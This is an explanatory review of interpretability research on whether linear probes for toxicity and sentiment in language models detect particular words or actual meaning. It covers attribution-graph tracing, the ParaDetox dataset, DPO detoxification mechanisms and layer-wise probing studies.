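# Lexical features in language model representations of toxicity and sentiment

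## What a probe reads, and what it means for a feature to be lexical

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it predicts the next word. A linear probe is a small classifier that uses those activations to estimate whether the text has some property, such as toxicity (roughly, rudeness or hostility strong enough to drive people out of a discussion), positive or negative sentiment toward its subject, or anger. Researchers use probes to study what a model represents. Developers can also use them to monitor a deployed model, because probes need little labelled data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports that a few hundred labelled examples are enough to train one.

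Suppose a probe for anger scores "I am furious" high and a neutral sentence low. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) points out that this result fits two explanations equally well: the model may represent anger, or it may represent the word "furious". The usual collections of emotional text cannot separate the two because they name the emotions they illustrate, so Keeman writes texts that convey an emotion without naming it. Similarly, a toxicity probe may be detecting only swear words, and a sentiment probe only words like "wonderful" and "tedious". This matters in practice because a monitor that responds to the word "kill" will flag a programmer who asks how to kill (stop) a Python process.

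### Inside the model

The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers (2,304 in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which works on each position separately and does most of the nonlinear computation. Both blocks read a token's vector and add their output to it. This running total is called the residual stream. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) writes its final value as the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added. The sum therefore includes the word's identity from the start, and later layers don't have to remove it. Information about the sentence as a whole has to come from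 the layers.

Single entries in these vectors seldom have a readable meaning. Researchers therefore train a second model that rewrites the activations, or the computations that produce them, as a combination of many learned directions with only a few active at once. These directions are sparse features. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, approximate the output of an MLP block as

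output ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i on this text, dᵢ is the direction it adds to the residual stream, and b is a constant. Most of the f's are zero. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace the MLP blocks with a sparse model of this general kind, the cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature found in one layer can also contribute to later layers. With it they draw attribution graphs, maps of which features contributed to a chosen number. That number is usually the model's score for some next token, but it can also be the score of a probe.

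A lexical feature responds to a particular word or small family of words in nearly any context. For example, a feature that is active on "idiot", "idiots" and "idiotic" in quarrels, dictionaries and apologies alike is lexical. A concept feature responds to a meaning, whatever words express it. The difference is one of degree, since a feature that covers twenty near-synonyms is partway to being a concept feature.

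To test whether a model uses a feature or component, researchers intervene on it. In ablation, they remove it during a forward pass (one run of the model over a text) and record what changes. In activation patching, they copy activations from one text's forward pass into another's. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran LLaMA-2-13B on a prompt that ends with a true statement, that Toronto is in Canada, and stored the residual stream at every layer and token position. They then ran the same prompt with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto", overwrote one vector at a time with its stored counterpart, and measured how far the model moved from answering "FALSE" towards answering "TRUE". Besides the position where the answer forms, the replacements that mattered were at the city's name and at the end of the statement, including its full stop. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the vectors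 at the name encode which city it is and those at the end encode whether the statement is true. If they are right, a single forward pass contains information about a word and information about the whole sentence at positions only a few tokens apart.

### The probe and its score

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear probe as a tool for examining the layers of a neural network one by one. The probe is deliberately simple because, as *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) explains, a powerful classifier's success may reflect what the classifier itself has learned rather than what the model already represents.

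The simplest recipe is the difference-in-means probe. Palit and colleagues gather 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative texts for each concept, set a fifth of them aside for validation, and take the residual-stream vector at the last token of each text. They average the vectors within each class and subtract:

θ = (mean of positive activations) − (mean of negative activations)

The result is a direction that points from the typical negative text to the typical positive one. The probe score of a new text with activation x is then

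score = θ·x

which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. To turn the score into a yes or no, Palit and colleagues put the threshold halfway between the average scores of the two classes. The distance of a score from the threshold is its margin.

Any average difference between the two sets of texts goes into θ, whether or not the researcher had it in mind. The score then depends only on the part of x that lies along θ. As Tsatsos notes, an activation can move any distance at right angles to the probe's direction without changing the score, so a model may hold a lot of information about a text that a given probe doesn't detect.

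Other methods give different directions. Logistic regression, the most common alternative, adjusts the weights step by step until they separate the examples well. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of which instructions a model follows when given several, compared the two methods on Llama-3.1-8B. Both separated the classes cleanly, but their directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.069, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Calling the direction found by one probe "the" toxicity direction of a model is therefore risky.

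The usual measure of a probe's quality is AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so a probe can rank texts well and still flag the wrong ones if the threshold is badly placed. A high AUROC also does not show what the probe has picked up. Testing that requires a comparison, such as a bag-of-words baseline, which is a classifier that gets only the words or short phrases in a text and no activations. *How Language Models Choose Sides* makes a similar comparison with surface features of its inputs. Its best probe reached 0.97, which is 0.47 above chance but only 0.17 above the result from surface features.

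### Word, register, meaning and intent

At least four things could raise the score of a toxicity or sentiment probe.

The word is the simplest. "Idiot" pushes the score up wherever it occurs, as "superb" does for sentiment.

Register is the style or genre of a text, such as a film review or a business letter, as distinct from what it says. *Register Variation Remains Stable Across 60 Languages* (2022) defines it as a variety of language associated with a specific context of production. If the toxic examples in a training set come from online quarrels and the harmless ones from an encyclopedia, a probe can do well by separating chat from formal prose. Palit and colleagues found a few sparse features that mark neutral, analytic or factual writing and lower the toxicity score. They also list as a limitation that probes may capture style instead of the concept the researcher intended.

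The meaning of a sentence depends on how its words combine. "Far from superb" contains the word "superb" but expresses the opposite judgement.

Philosophers of language distinguish what a person says from what the person intends to convey or do by saying it. The two differ in irony, where "Well done, genius" is literally praise but usually meant as an insult. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) studies a related case, in which one person uses a harmful phrase and another repeats it to object. Across 1,826 such pairs, the objection shared a run of more than three words, on average, with the statement it answered. The shared words serve opposite purposes, but the rest of the sentence often makes the purpose clear (as in "the charge that … arises from medieval stereotypes"), and in those cases a detector of sentence meaning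 would be enough.

How far down this list a toxicity probe should reach depends on what toxicity is, and papers define it differently. The instructions for classifying messages in *ToxiFrench* (2025), a French benchmark, base it on the author's intent and the intensity of the remark. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, reject intent as the criterion. They call an utterance toxic when an audience perceives it as breaking the relevant norms and feels stress as a result, so a vicious message in Chinese scores low if its recipient reads no Chinese. On that view, a probe on the text alone cannot fully detect toxicity and can at best estimate how an assumed or average audience would take the words. This is a serious objection to talk of "the concept of toxicity", but the narrower question remains, because even an average reader goes by more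 than vocabulary.

### Four sentences

Four mild sentences show the difference between a word and a concept. They cover every combination of with or without an insulting word and with or without an insult. In this example, the word detector responds to "idiot" and similar words, while the concept detector responds to insults, however phrased.

| Sentence | Insulting word | Insult meant | Word detector | Concept detector |
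|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are an idiot." | present | yes | insult | insult |
| "Nobody thinks you are an idiot." | present | no | insult | no insult |
| "Thinking was never your strong point." | absent | yes | no insult | insult |
| "Patience was always your strong point." | absent | no | no insult | no insult |

All four sentences contain "you" or "your", so a detector cannot succeed just by detecting that the speaker is addressing somebody. The table also assumes that the speaker is sincere. The last sentence would be an insult too if someone said it sarcastically to a man who had just kicked a vending machine, but its wording would be the same.

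The detectors agree on the first and last sentences and disagree on the middle two. Both kinds of mismatch occur in real text. Under the *ToxiFrench* instructions, a message can be toxic without an explicit insult and harmless despite vulgar words. A common harmless case is software developers calling themselves or their own work stupid. *A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions* (2020) found that the toxicity detectors of the time often misclassified such remarks. But both detectors will score almost perfectly on a dataset where most toxic texts resemble the first sentence and most harmless ones resemble the last. According to Tsatsos, most datasets of harmful requests have this weakness, because their harmful and harmless halves use visibly different vocabularies.

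### One model, both kinds of information

A model can represent a concept even if a probe for that concept follows words. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model's vector has only two entries. The first is 2 if the text contains an insulting word and 0 if it does not. The second is 1 if the text is an insult and 0 if it is not. The four sentences then have the vectors (2, 1), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the second entry represents the concept without error.

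A difference-in-means probe fitted with the first sentence as the positive example and the last as the negative one has direction θ = (2, 1). The four sentences score 5, 4, 1 and 0, and the threshold is 2.5, so the probe flags "Nobody thinks you are an idiot" and passes "Thinking was never your strong point", as a word detector would. Fitting the probe to all four sentences, labelled by whether an insult is meant, gives θ = (0, 1), because the word contributes equally to both averages and cancels. This probe classifies every sentence correctly. The model is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the examples used to fit the probe.

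Sometimes the limitation may lie in the model. Marks and Tegmark plotted activations for statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". In LLaMA-2-7B, the smallest model they plotted, the activations clustered by surface details such as the presence of "eighty". In the 70-billion-parameter version, true statements separated from false ones along a common direction for "larger than" and "smaller than". These plots show only the directions in which the activations vary most, so the smaller model could still have represented truth more weakly along other directions.

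Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, also found direct evidence of both kinds of information in one model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They computed directions for emotions and compared the model's responses to users who say they feel an emotion and users who say they do not. At the emotion word, the early layers respond in much the same way to both. By the late layers, the response to the negated statement has dropped almost to zero, while the response to the affirmed one remains strong. A researcher who probed only the early layers would therefore find a word detector and miss the model's later sensitivity to negation.

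## Toxicity: tracing a probe's score to two early word features

In August 2026 Palit and colleagues published Concept-Targeted Attribution, a method for finding which parts of a model's computation produce a probe's score. When they applied it to toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, the two best predictors of the score were features in the model's first layer. One responds to slurs about people's mental capacity, and the other to swear words and targeted slurs. This is direct evidence that a toxicity probe's score can depend largely on vocabulary. It is weaker evidence about how the model represents toxicity, because the toxic and clean texts used to build the probe differ mainly in their offensive words.

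### How the method works

Attribution graphs usually explain a next-token score, but a model can represent something about a text that its next-token prediction doesn't show. Palit and colleagues give the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic message and continues with "The platform". The model may predict the harmless word "removed". A graph for that word explains the prediction, but not how the model recognised the quotation as toxic. They therefore build graphs by the usual procedure, but trace the score of a probe instead of the score of a word.

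They first fit a difference-in-means probe at each layer and scale its direction θ to length one. They then choose to explain the layer where the average score of the toxic texts rises most steeply, provided that accuracy there is close to its peak. For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, whose layers run from 0 to 25, this is layer 22. The most accurate layer is not necessarily the right one to explain, because the residual stream can retain information that the model computed many layers earlier.

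Next they replace the MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. At each layer ℓ, an encoder turns the MLP's input h into a list of feature strengths z:

z_ℓ = ReLU(W_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The transcoder then estimates the output of the MLP at layer k from the features of that layer and of all earlier ones:

output_k ≈ Σ_{ℓ ≤ k} D_{ℓ→k} z_ℓ + c_k

The matrix D_{ℓ→k} holds the directions that the features of layer ℓ add at layer k, and c_k is a constant. The graph therefore needs only one node for a swear-word feature from layer 0, rather than a copy at every layer.

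The model still contains other nonlinear steps, chiefly the attention patterns and the normalisation of activations. Palit and colleagues freeze these at the values they take on the text in question. What remains is linear, so the effect of feature n on a later feature m is a sum of products:

a(n → m) = Σ_s d_n^s · J_s · e_m

In this formula, d_n^s is the direction that feature n adds at layer s, J_s is the frozen map that carries a change at layer s forward to the later layer and token, and e_m is the direction feature m responds to. At the end of the chain, where the target is the probe, θ replaces e_m. They then prune the graph, keeping the features that together account for 80% of the effect on the target and the links that account for 95% of the effect that remains.

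Each graph explains the score of one text. To find features that matter across texts, Palit and colleagues try to predict the margin y of each text from the features in its graph:

y = θ·x − τ

ŷ = w₀ + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₀₀p₁₀₀

τ is the probe's threshold. Each p is 1 if a given feature is present among the most active features of the graph and 0 if it is absent. They fit the weights by ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Some such restraint is necessary because they have only 100 texts for 100 features, and ordinary regression could fit those almost perfectly by chance. They fit the weights on four fifths of the texts, predict the margins of the remaining fifth, and rotate until they have a prediction for every text. Their main measure is the rank correlation between predicted and actual margins, which is 1 if the two orderings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

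### Two features in layer 0

At layer 22, a variant of the toxicity probe classified 90.0% of the validation texts correctly. To measure accuracy, Palit and colleagues reduced the activations to 200 dimensions and corrected θ for the spread of the activations within each class. The graphs trace the uncorrected θ, which may point in a considerably different direction.

The rank correlation for toxicity exceeded 0.66 at every layer and peaked at 0.86 at layer 10. Two features dominated the prediction. L0/F8116 (layer 0, feature 8116) is active on derogatory language about mental capacity and rationality, and L0/F4345 on strong expletives and targeted slurs. Each was present in roughly half of the prompts and moved the predicted margin by more than 17 points when present. Without them, the predicted margin changed sign. Palit and colleagues call the result a "concentrated and lexically grounded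 circuit".

Both features are in layer 0, which supports that description. The MLP in this layer reads each token's vector after a single attention block, when the vector contains the identity of the word and perhaps some information about its neighbours, but the model has had little opportunity to compute the meaning of the sentence. Later features also contributed, including L5/F6028, which is active in prompts that put harm in a context, and L14/F13558, but they added less than the two in layer 0.

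If a yes/no feature were present in exactly the half of the prompts with the higher margins, that feature alone would give a rank correlation of √3/2, or about 0.87. The reported peak of 0.86 is therefore roughly what one good yes/no detector of offensive words would achieve. It does not show that the features can order the texts within each half, for example by separating mild insults from vicious ones.

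The name given to L0/F4345 also needs a caveat. In the same study's sentiment experiment, this feature was present in 87 of 100 film-review prompts, both favourable and unfavourable, though few film reviews contain slurs. Either the feature also responds to something else that reviews and abusive comments share, or it was counted as present when it was only weakly active. The analysis cannot distinguish these cases because it records only whether a feature is active, not how strongly. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, which may be a small and unrepresentative share of all the texts that activate it.

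### Do the same features recur?

Graphs vary widely between texts, so Palit and colleagues checked whether their best predictors recur. For each of the four concepts they studied (toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness), they compared how often these features appear in the graphs of the 100 prompts with the rate expected for a random feature. The top features appeared 6 to 21 times as often, and the difference was strongest and most stable for toxicity and sentiment. Palit and colleagues conclude that many different circuits share a common core.

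The comparison favours that conclusion more than it should. A feature present in two prompts out of 100 can hardly help to predict the other 98, so a search for good predictors will mostly return common features. A random sparse feature is rare by design, so even a feature for commas would easily beat it. A stricter test would compare the top predictors with other features that are equally common in ordinary text.

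They also predicted probe accuracy from the shape of the graphs. A model using 35 structural measurements, such as the density of links, predicted accuracy across layers and concepts with a rank correlation of 0.91 in Gemma-2-2B. For toxicity, the clearest sign that a layer's probe was accurate was that a few features accounted for most of the influence on its score. This is consistent with a probe that depends on a handful of word features, but a strong and compact concept feature would produce the same pattern.

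### What happens when the features are removed

A feature can predict a score without contributing to it, so Palit and colleagues also ran ablations on 50 prompts per concept. For each prompt, they built one graph for the probe score and one for the next token. They then removed the features found only in the probe-score graph, only in the next-token graph, or in both.

| Features removed | Gemma-2-2B: probe score | Gemma-2-2B: next token changed | Llama-3.2-1B: probe score | Llama-3.2-1B: next token changed |
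|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 0.43 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | −0.10 | 0% |
| Only in the next token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 0.43 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 0.67 | 78% |

In Gemma-2-2B, removing about 190 features that belonged only to the probe's graph cut the toxicity score by 60% and never changed the next token. Removing about 347 features that belonged only to the next token's graph always changed the token but barely changed the score. Meta's Llama-3.2-1B showed the same pattern at layer 14, where its probe was 90.9% accurate. Its scores are on a much smaller scale than Gemma's, so only the pattern is comparable. Removing the features shared by both graphs lowered the score in Gemma but raised it in Llama.

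Palit and colleagues do not report removing an equal number of random features, which is the usual check that an effect does not come from general damage to the model. Removing the next-token features is a partial substitute. There were more of them, and removing them hardly affected the score, so the drop after removing the probe's features is probably specific to those features. The drop is also close to what we should expect, because the method selects features that raise the probe score.

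Palit and colleagues removed whole groups of features and don't report ablating L0/F8116 and L0/F4345 alone, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of these two word features. They analyzed individual features only in Gemma-2-2B. In Llama, they repeated the ablations and the graph-shape analysis but did not identify any word features. The claim that two early word features account for much of a toxicity score therefore rests on one model with about two billion parameters, and on correlations across 100 prompts.

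The graphs also don't show why the model attends to particular words. The probe reads only the last token, and the swear word may be ten tokens earlier, so attention has to carry the information across. The graph shows how much of the word feature's effect arrives, but it treats the attention patterns as fixed. Suppose a model attends strongly to "idiot" when the speaker addresses someone and weakly when the speaker quotes a dictionary. The graph would still start from a word feature in layer 0, even though the model had taken the context into account. Early word features in a graph are therefore compatible with some sensitivity to meaning later in the model.

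### What the training pairs allow a probe to learn

Palit and colleagues fitted their toxicity probe to ParaDetox, a collection of toxic sentences with polite rewrites. They argue that because both versions of a sentence have the same topic, a probe cannot rely on topical keywords and must instead isolate the "latent intent to harm". They are right that pairing prevents a probe from relying on topic. Otherwise, if the toxic texts were about politics and the clean ones about gardening, a probe could succeed by detecting politics.

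But offensive words are not topical words. With n complete pairs, the difference between the average toxic activation μ⁺ and the average clean activation μ⁻ equals the average difference within pairs:

μ⁺ − μ⁻ = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ⁻)

Anything the two versions share cancels, leaving the average effect of the edit. Palit and colleagues sampled each class at random, so some pairs may be incomplete, but anything equally common in both classes still cancels. What the probe learned therefore depends on the editors' changes.

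For *ParaDetox*, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) took 21,000 sentences from Wikipedia comments, Reddit and Twitter that a classifier had rated as toxic with high confidence. Crowd workers rewrote each one to remove the offensive tone and keep the meaning. Other workers checked that the meaning had survived and that the new version contained no "offenses or swear words". This left 12,610 toxic sentences with one to three rewrites each.

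The workers made only 1.36 changes per sentence on average, where a change means deleting, inserting or replacing a word or a run of adjacent words. Typical examples turn "this moron" into "this person" and "some idiots" into "some people". Edits to five of the most common swear words and their variants made up about 28% of all changes in the Reddit sentences and 22% in the Twitter sentences. The figure for the Wikipedia comments was only 3%, but these counts exclude edits to other insults, such as "moron".

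Logacheva and colleagues evaluated a baseline that only deletes swear words, which gives a better measure of how much toxicity depends on words alone. A toxicity classifier rated 81% of the baseline's outputs as non-toxic, compared with 96% of the human rewrites and 2% of the unedited sentences. The classifier might itself depend on swear words, but human assessors also accepted 78.5% of the outputs as non-toxic in a sample of 200 sentences. For about four in five sentences, then, deleting words that a program can find in a list is enough to move the sentence from the toxic class to the clean one.

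The sentences left out of the collection matter as much, because a concept detector would flag them as toxic and a word detector would miss them. Workers could mark a text as impossible to rewrite if removing the offence would change its meaning, and Logacheva and colleagues preferred to leave such texts out. One was a remark that feminists cannot be good mothers or wives, which contains no offensive word. "Thinking was never your strong point" would probably have been left out too.

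The collection also includes the opposite case, a harmless Reddit comment that uses a swear word to praise a ham sandwich. The comment is labeled toxic, which favors a probe that detects words. A probe that had isolated the intent to harm would classify it as harmless, which would count as an error.

Later work from the same group states this choice directly. *MultiParaDetox* (Dementieva, Babakov and Panchenko, 2024) extends the procedure to Russian, Ukrainian and Spanish, and purposely includes only explicit toxicity. It describes the task as rewriting from a rude to a neutral style, and excludes implicit toxicity because a rewrite that keeps a toxic message is still toxic. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024), which adds five more languages, limits toxicity to vulgar or profane language and allows the overall message to be neutral. These definitions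 suit datasets for training programs to clean up rude text, but not a study of whether a model represents hostility.

The two halves differ in more than offensive words. The workers also corrected spelling, capital letters and punctuation, and replaced colloquial phrases with more formal ones. The rewrites are shorter, averaging 10.4 words against 12.1 for the originals. A probe could use any of these differences, particularly punctuation, because it reads the last token. If the rewrites end in a full stop more often than the originals do, part of the score may reflect punctuation rather than toxicity. Palit and colleagues do not report a bag-of-words baseline on the same texts, which would show how much of the 90.0% can be achieved from vocabulary alone, without a language model.

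The finding about the two word features remains credible, and the way ParaDetox was built helps to explain it. But the finding applies to a probe fitted to rude sentences and their polite versions. Gemma-2-2B might also represent insults in general, but a probe fitted to these pairs would probably not use that representation. Pairs in which the toxic half contains no obviously toxic words would make a more informative test. *CausalDetox* (2026) describes a possible source called PARATOX, a synthetic set of toxic and non-toxic paraphrases, part of which starts from human-curated examples of implicit hate speech.

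### Earlier work on vectors that promote toxic words

Before anyone traced a toxicity probe through sparse features, researchers had studied the other end of the process, where a model produces toxic words. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined GPT-2 medium, a model with 24 layers. They used the fact that the output of an MLP block is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

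MLP(x) = Σᵢ σ(kᵢ·x) vᵢ

Each neuron i has a key vector kᵢ, which determines when the neuron is active, and a value vector vᵢ, which the neuron adds to the residual stream. The function σ turns the match between the key and the input into a strength that scales vᵢ. To see how a value vector affects the output, Lee and colleagues took its dot product with the vector of every word in the vocabulary. The value vector makes the words with the highest products more likely.

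A toxicity probe fitted to comments labelled by people reached 94% accuracy. Many of the value vectors most similar to its direction promote families of related words. One in layer 19 promotes swear words along with "garbage" and "trash". Another, in layer 12, promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and one in layer 16 promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward". The last two are closer to contempt and moral condemnation and are unrelated to profanity, although each still covers a limited set of words.

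Subtracting such a vector from the residual stream made the model's text less toxic. Lee and colleagues tested this on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic continuations. The average score from an automatic toxicity detector fell from 0.453 to 0.305 when they subtracted the layer-19 vector, and to 0.245 when they subtracted the probe direction. A lower score need not mean that all of the hostility has gone, however. In one of their examples, the original model continued "You are such a piece of" with a swear word, and the altered model continued it with "work", which still makes the sentence an insult.

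The method of inspection also favours a lexical reading, because multiplying a vector with the vocabulary always produces a list of words. Even a single vector for hostility in general would probably have swear words at the top of its list, since hostile writers use them. The lists show which words a vector promotes, but not whether the model uses it for anything else.

Lee and colleagues then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the model to avoid toxic text. DPO raises the probability of preferred continuations relative to rejected ones. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, but the toxic value vectors hardly changed. The model had learned small adjustments across many layers that made the corresponding neurons less active. When they multiplied just seven key vectors by ten, the score returned to 0.458, close to its value before DPO.

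Later studies confirmed that such vectors exist but found that they explain less than this account suggests. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the analysis on four models, including Gemma-2-2B. Setting each original model's 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. Only three neurons in Gemma had an offensive word among their ten most promoted tokens, and these accounted for 0.4% of the effect. Most of the effect came from small changes spread over many neurons, including both neurons that promote toxic words and neurons that suppress them. Transferring the changes in all of these groups recovered at least 85% of the effect in every model.

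Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, reached a similar conclusion by removing vectors. Removing the 500 most toxic value vectors lowered GPT-2 medium's toxicity score by only 0.08, and that of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, by only 0.04. They attribute this to the weighted sum, in which a neuron's strength can be negative. A vector that suppresses swear words at positive strength promotes them at negative strength, so the remaining vectors can make up for the missing ones. Duan and colleagues propose removing a whole subspace instead, meaning all combinations of several toxic directions that recur across layers. But they decide which directions are toxic by counting how many of each direction's top words appear on a list of bad words, so the procedure selects for offensive vocabulary from the outset. They note that another signal could replace the list.

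These results are compatible with those of Palit and colleagues. A probe can depend on a few features that detect offensive words in the input, while the model's ability to produce such words is spread across thousands of neurons. The ablations in Gemma-2-2B also suggest that detecting toxicity and choosing the next word rely on partly separate features.

The words a toxicity probe finds also depend on which kinds of toxicity are common in its data. Cho, Kim and Ko (2025), in *DAPI*, used 159,571 labelled comments, of which 8,449 were obscene and only 478 contained threats. A single toxicity probe for GPT-2 Large pointed towards swear words. When Cho and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each category and pushed the probes apart during training, each probe still pointed towards particular words, but more specific ones. The threat probe pointed towards words such as "kill" and "stabbing",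 and the probe for identity-based hate pointed towards "homosexuals", "gays" and "lesbians". Those are names for the people such comments attack, and most sentences that contain them are harmless.

Some recent work with sparse features selects for words even more directly. To find features for reducing toxicity, *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) reports feeding the model a string of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms and keeping relevant features that were strongly or frequently active. Such a search will find word features whether or not the model also has features for hostile meaning. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a broader search for features active substantially more often on toxic examples than on clean ones, and uses them as a rule-based classifier without interpreting them first. Whether that classifier detects words again depends on the examples, but users can trace every flag to a feature,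 a layer and a token, and so can see when a single swear word caused it.

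## Toxicity that does not depend on toxic words

The two early features that Palit and colleagues found respond to slurs and swear words. Threats, contempt for a group and veiled calls to violence often contain no such words. Models probably encode some of this less explicit toxicity, but most studies of it cannot fully separate meaning from vocabulary. No published work seems to trace it to individual sparse features.

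### Six kinds of toxicity, layer by layer

*Aligned Probing* (Waldis, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 20 models with seven or eight billion parameters, mainly from the OLMo, Llama and Mistral families. It used 22,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text fragments paired with their original continuations. The labels came from Google's Perspective API, which automatically rates a text from 0 to 1 for general toxicity and for five narrower attributes: profanity, insults, sexually explicit language, identity attacks and threats.

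At each layer, Waldis and colleagues averaged the activations of all the tokens in a text and fitted a linear probe to predict its Perspective score t. They measured how strongly the layer encodes an attribute by the correlation between the predicted and actual scores:

s = corr(t̂, t)

A prompt's toxicity could be predicted from its own activations with a correlation of up to 0.83, averaged over six pre-trained models and all six attributes. The activations of the model's continuation still predicted the prompt's toxicity with a correlation of 0.73, and they predicted the continuation's toxicity with a correlation of 0.72.

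To find out which attributes depend on single words, Waldis and colleagues also scored every word of a prompt separately and compared the highest-scoring word with the whole prompt:

ζ = (score of the most toxic word) − (score of the whole prompt)

If "damn" alone scores higher than the sentence containing it, ζ is positive and the word probably accounts for the score. If the sentence scores higher than any of its words, the toxicity comes from the combination of words.

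| Attribute | Average score of the prompts | Most toxic word compared with the whole prompt | Models' toxicity after a toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| General toxicity | 0.19 | higher | 0.67 |
| Profanity | 0.12 | higher | 0.63 |
| Sexually explicit | 0.08 | higher | 0.67 |
| Insult | 0.10 | similar or lower | 0.57 |
| Identity attack | 0.06 | similar or lower | 0.55 |
| Threat | 0.04 | similar or lower | 0.54 |

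The last column gives the score of the most toxic of 25 continuations, averaged over prompts.

Information about toxicity peaked in the first third of the layers and then declined. Attributes that depend on single words, such as sexually explicit language, peaked in the lower layers. More contextual attributes, such as threats, peaked higher up and were harder to predict. Waldis and colleagues give an exact layer only for identity attacks, which peaked at layer 7. These models have 32 layers, so even this "higher" peak is early. By layer 7, several rounds of attention could have combined "kill" with "you", which may be enough to recognise many threats without much understanding of the situation.

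The order of the peaks fits the idea that models detect toxic words first and toxic combinations later, but the labels make this result hard to interpret. Perspective is a classifier, and ζ measures how much its scores depend on single words. A probe that predicts those scores well may reproduce that dependence. Threats are also rare in the prompts. The average threat score is only 0.04, so in most prompts both terms of ζ and their difference are close to zero, whether or not threats depend on context. The example prompt for threat, "If you want to kill …", contains an obvious trigger word.

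Averaging over tokens also favours early layers. A swear word contributes its own vector to the average, so a probe can detect it before attention has moved any information between tokens. Both studies find word information early, but the layers at which their probes work best are not comparable because Palit and colleagues probe only the last token.

### Do models that encode toxicity produce less of it?

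Waldis and colleagues report that models with less toxic output encode the toxicity of their input more strongly. Across 12 models, the correlation between output toxicity and the strength of this encoding reached −0.89 for toxic prompts when they probed the activations of the continuation. If this relationship is causal, removing information about toxicity from a model could make its output more toxic.

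However, six of the 12 models are instruction-tuned, meaning that their developers trained them further to follow requests. Instruction tuning both lowers toxicity and strengthens the encoding of the input's toxicity, so it could produce the correlation on its own. For toxic prompts, Waldis and colleagues list toxicity scores between 0.58 and 0.63 for the six pre-trained models and between 0.21 and 0.42 for the six instruction-tuned ones. Whether a model is instruction-tuned has a correlation of −0.94 with its toxicity, which is stronger than the correlation between its toxicity and how strongly it encodes the input's toxicity.

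Detoxified models are also an exception to the pattern. Training Llama-3 with DPO reduced the toxicity of its responses to toxic prompts from 0.63 to 0.29, but it also reduced the information about toxicity in the model's activations. The activations lost information about unrelated properties too, such as input length, so DPO had changed much more than toxicity.

To get causal evidence, Waldis and colleagues skipped one layer of OLMo at a time, from layer 2 to layer 10, and had the model continue the prompts. Toxicity rose by 2.0 points out of 100 on average and by 6.2 points without layer 7, which encodes input toxicity strongly. Profanity rose by up to 16.0 points, but threats increased only slightly. This is some evidence that the early layers help the model avoid toxic continuations, particularly profane ones. But skipping a layer removes everything it computes, and a damaged model might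 become more toxic for other reasons. Skipping layers that encode little about toxicity would help rule this out, but the experiment covered only layers that encode it strongly.

### Training on toxic text

If a model's representation of toxicity depends on its training data, then adding toxic text to that data should improve the representation. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, from scratch on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and added posts from the anonymous forum 4chan. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% across versions.

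Their reasoning is that a model has more features to represent than dimensions to put them in, so the directions of different features must overlap. They define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, for all j ≠ i

where each v is a direction of length one. In a toy transformer with a four-dimensional residual stream, the entanglement of a rare feature dropped as Li and colleagues added data about it. They expected the same for toxicity, which is rare in filtered text. For OLMo-1B they did not report entanglement, but measured how accurately linear probes could detect toxicity.

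Li and colleagues took 8,960 statements from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset of toxic and benign statements about 13 minority groups. They fitted one probe to the last-token output of each attention head, using four fifths of the statements, and tested it on the rest. The model trained with 25% 4chan text had higher average accuracy than the model trained only on C4 (95% confidence interval for the difference: 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points). It also had more heads with unusually high accuracy, which was more important for their purpose.

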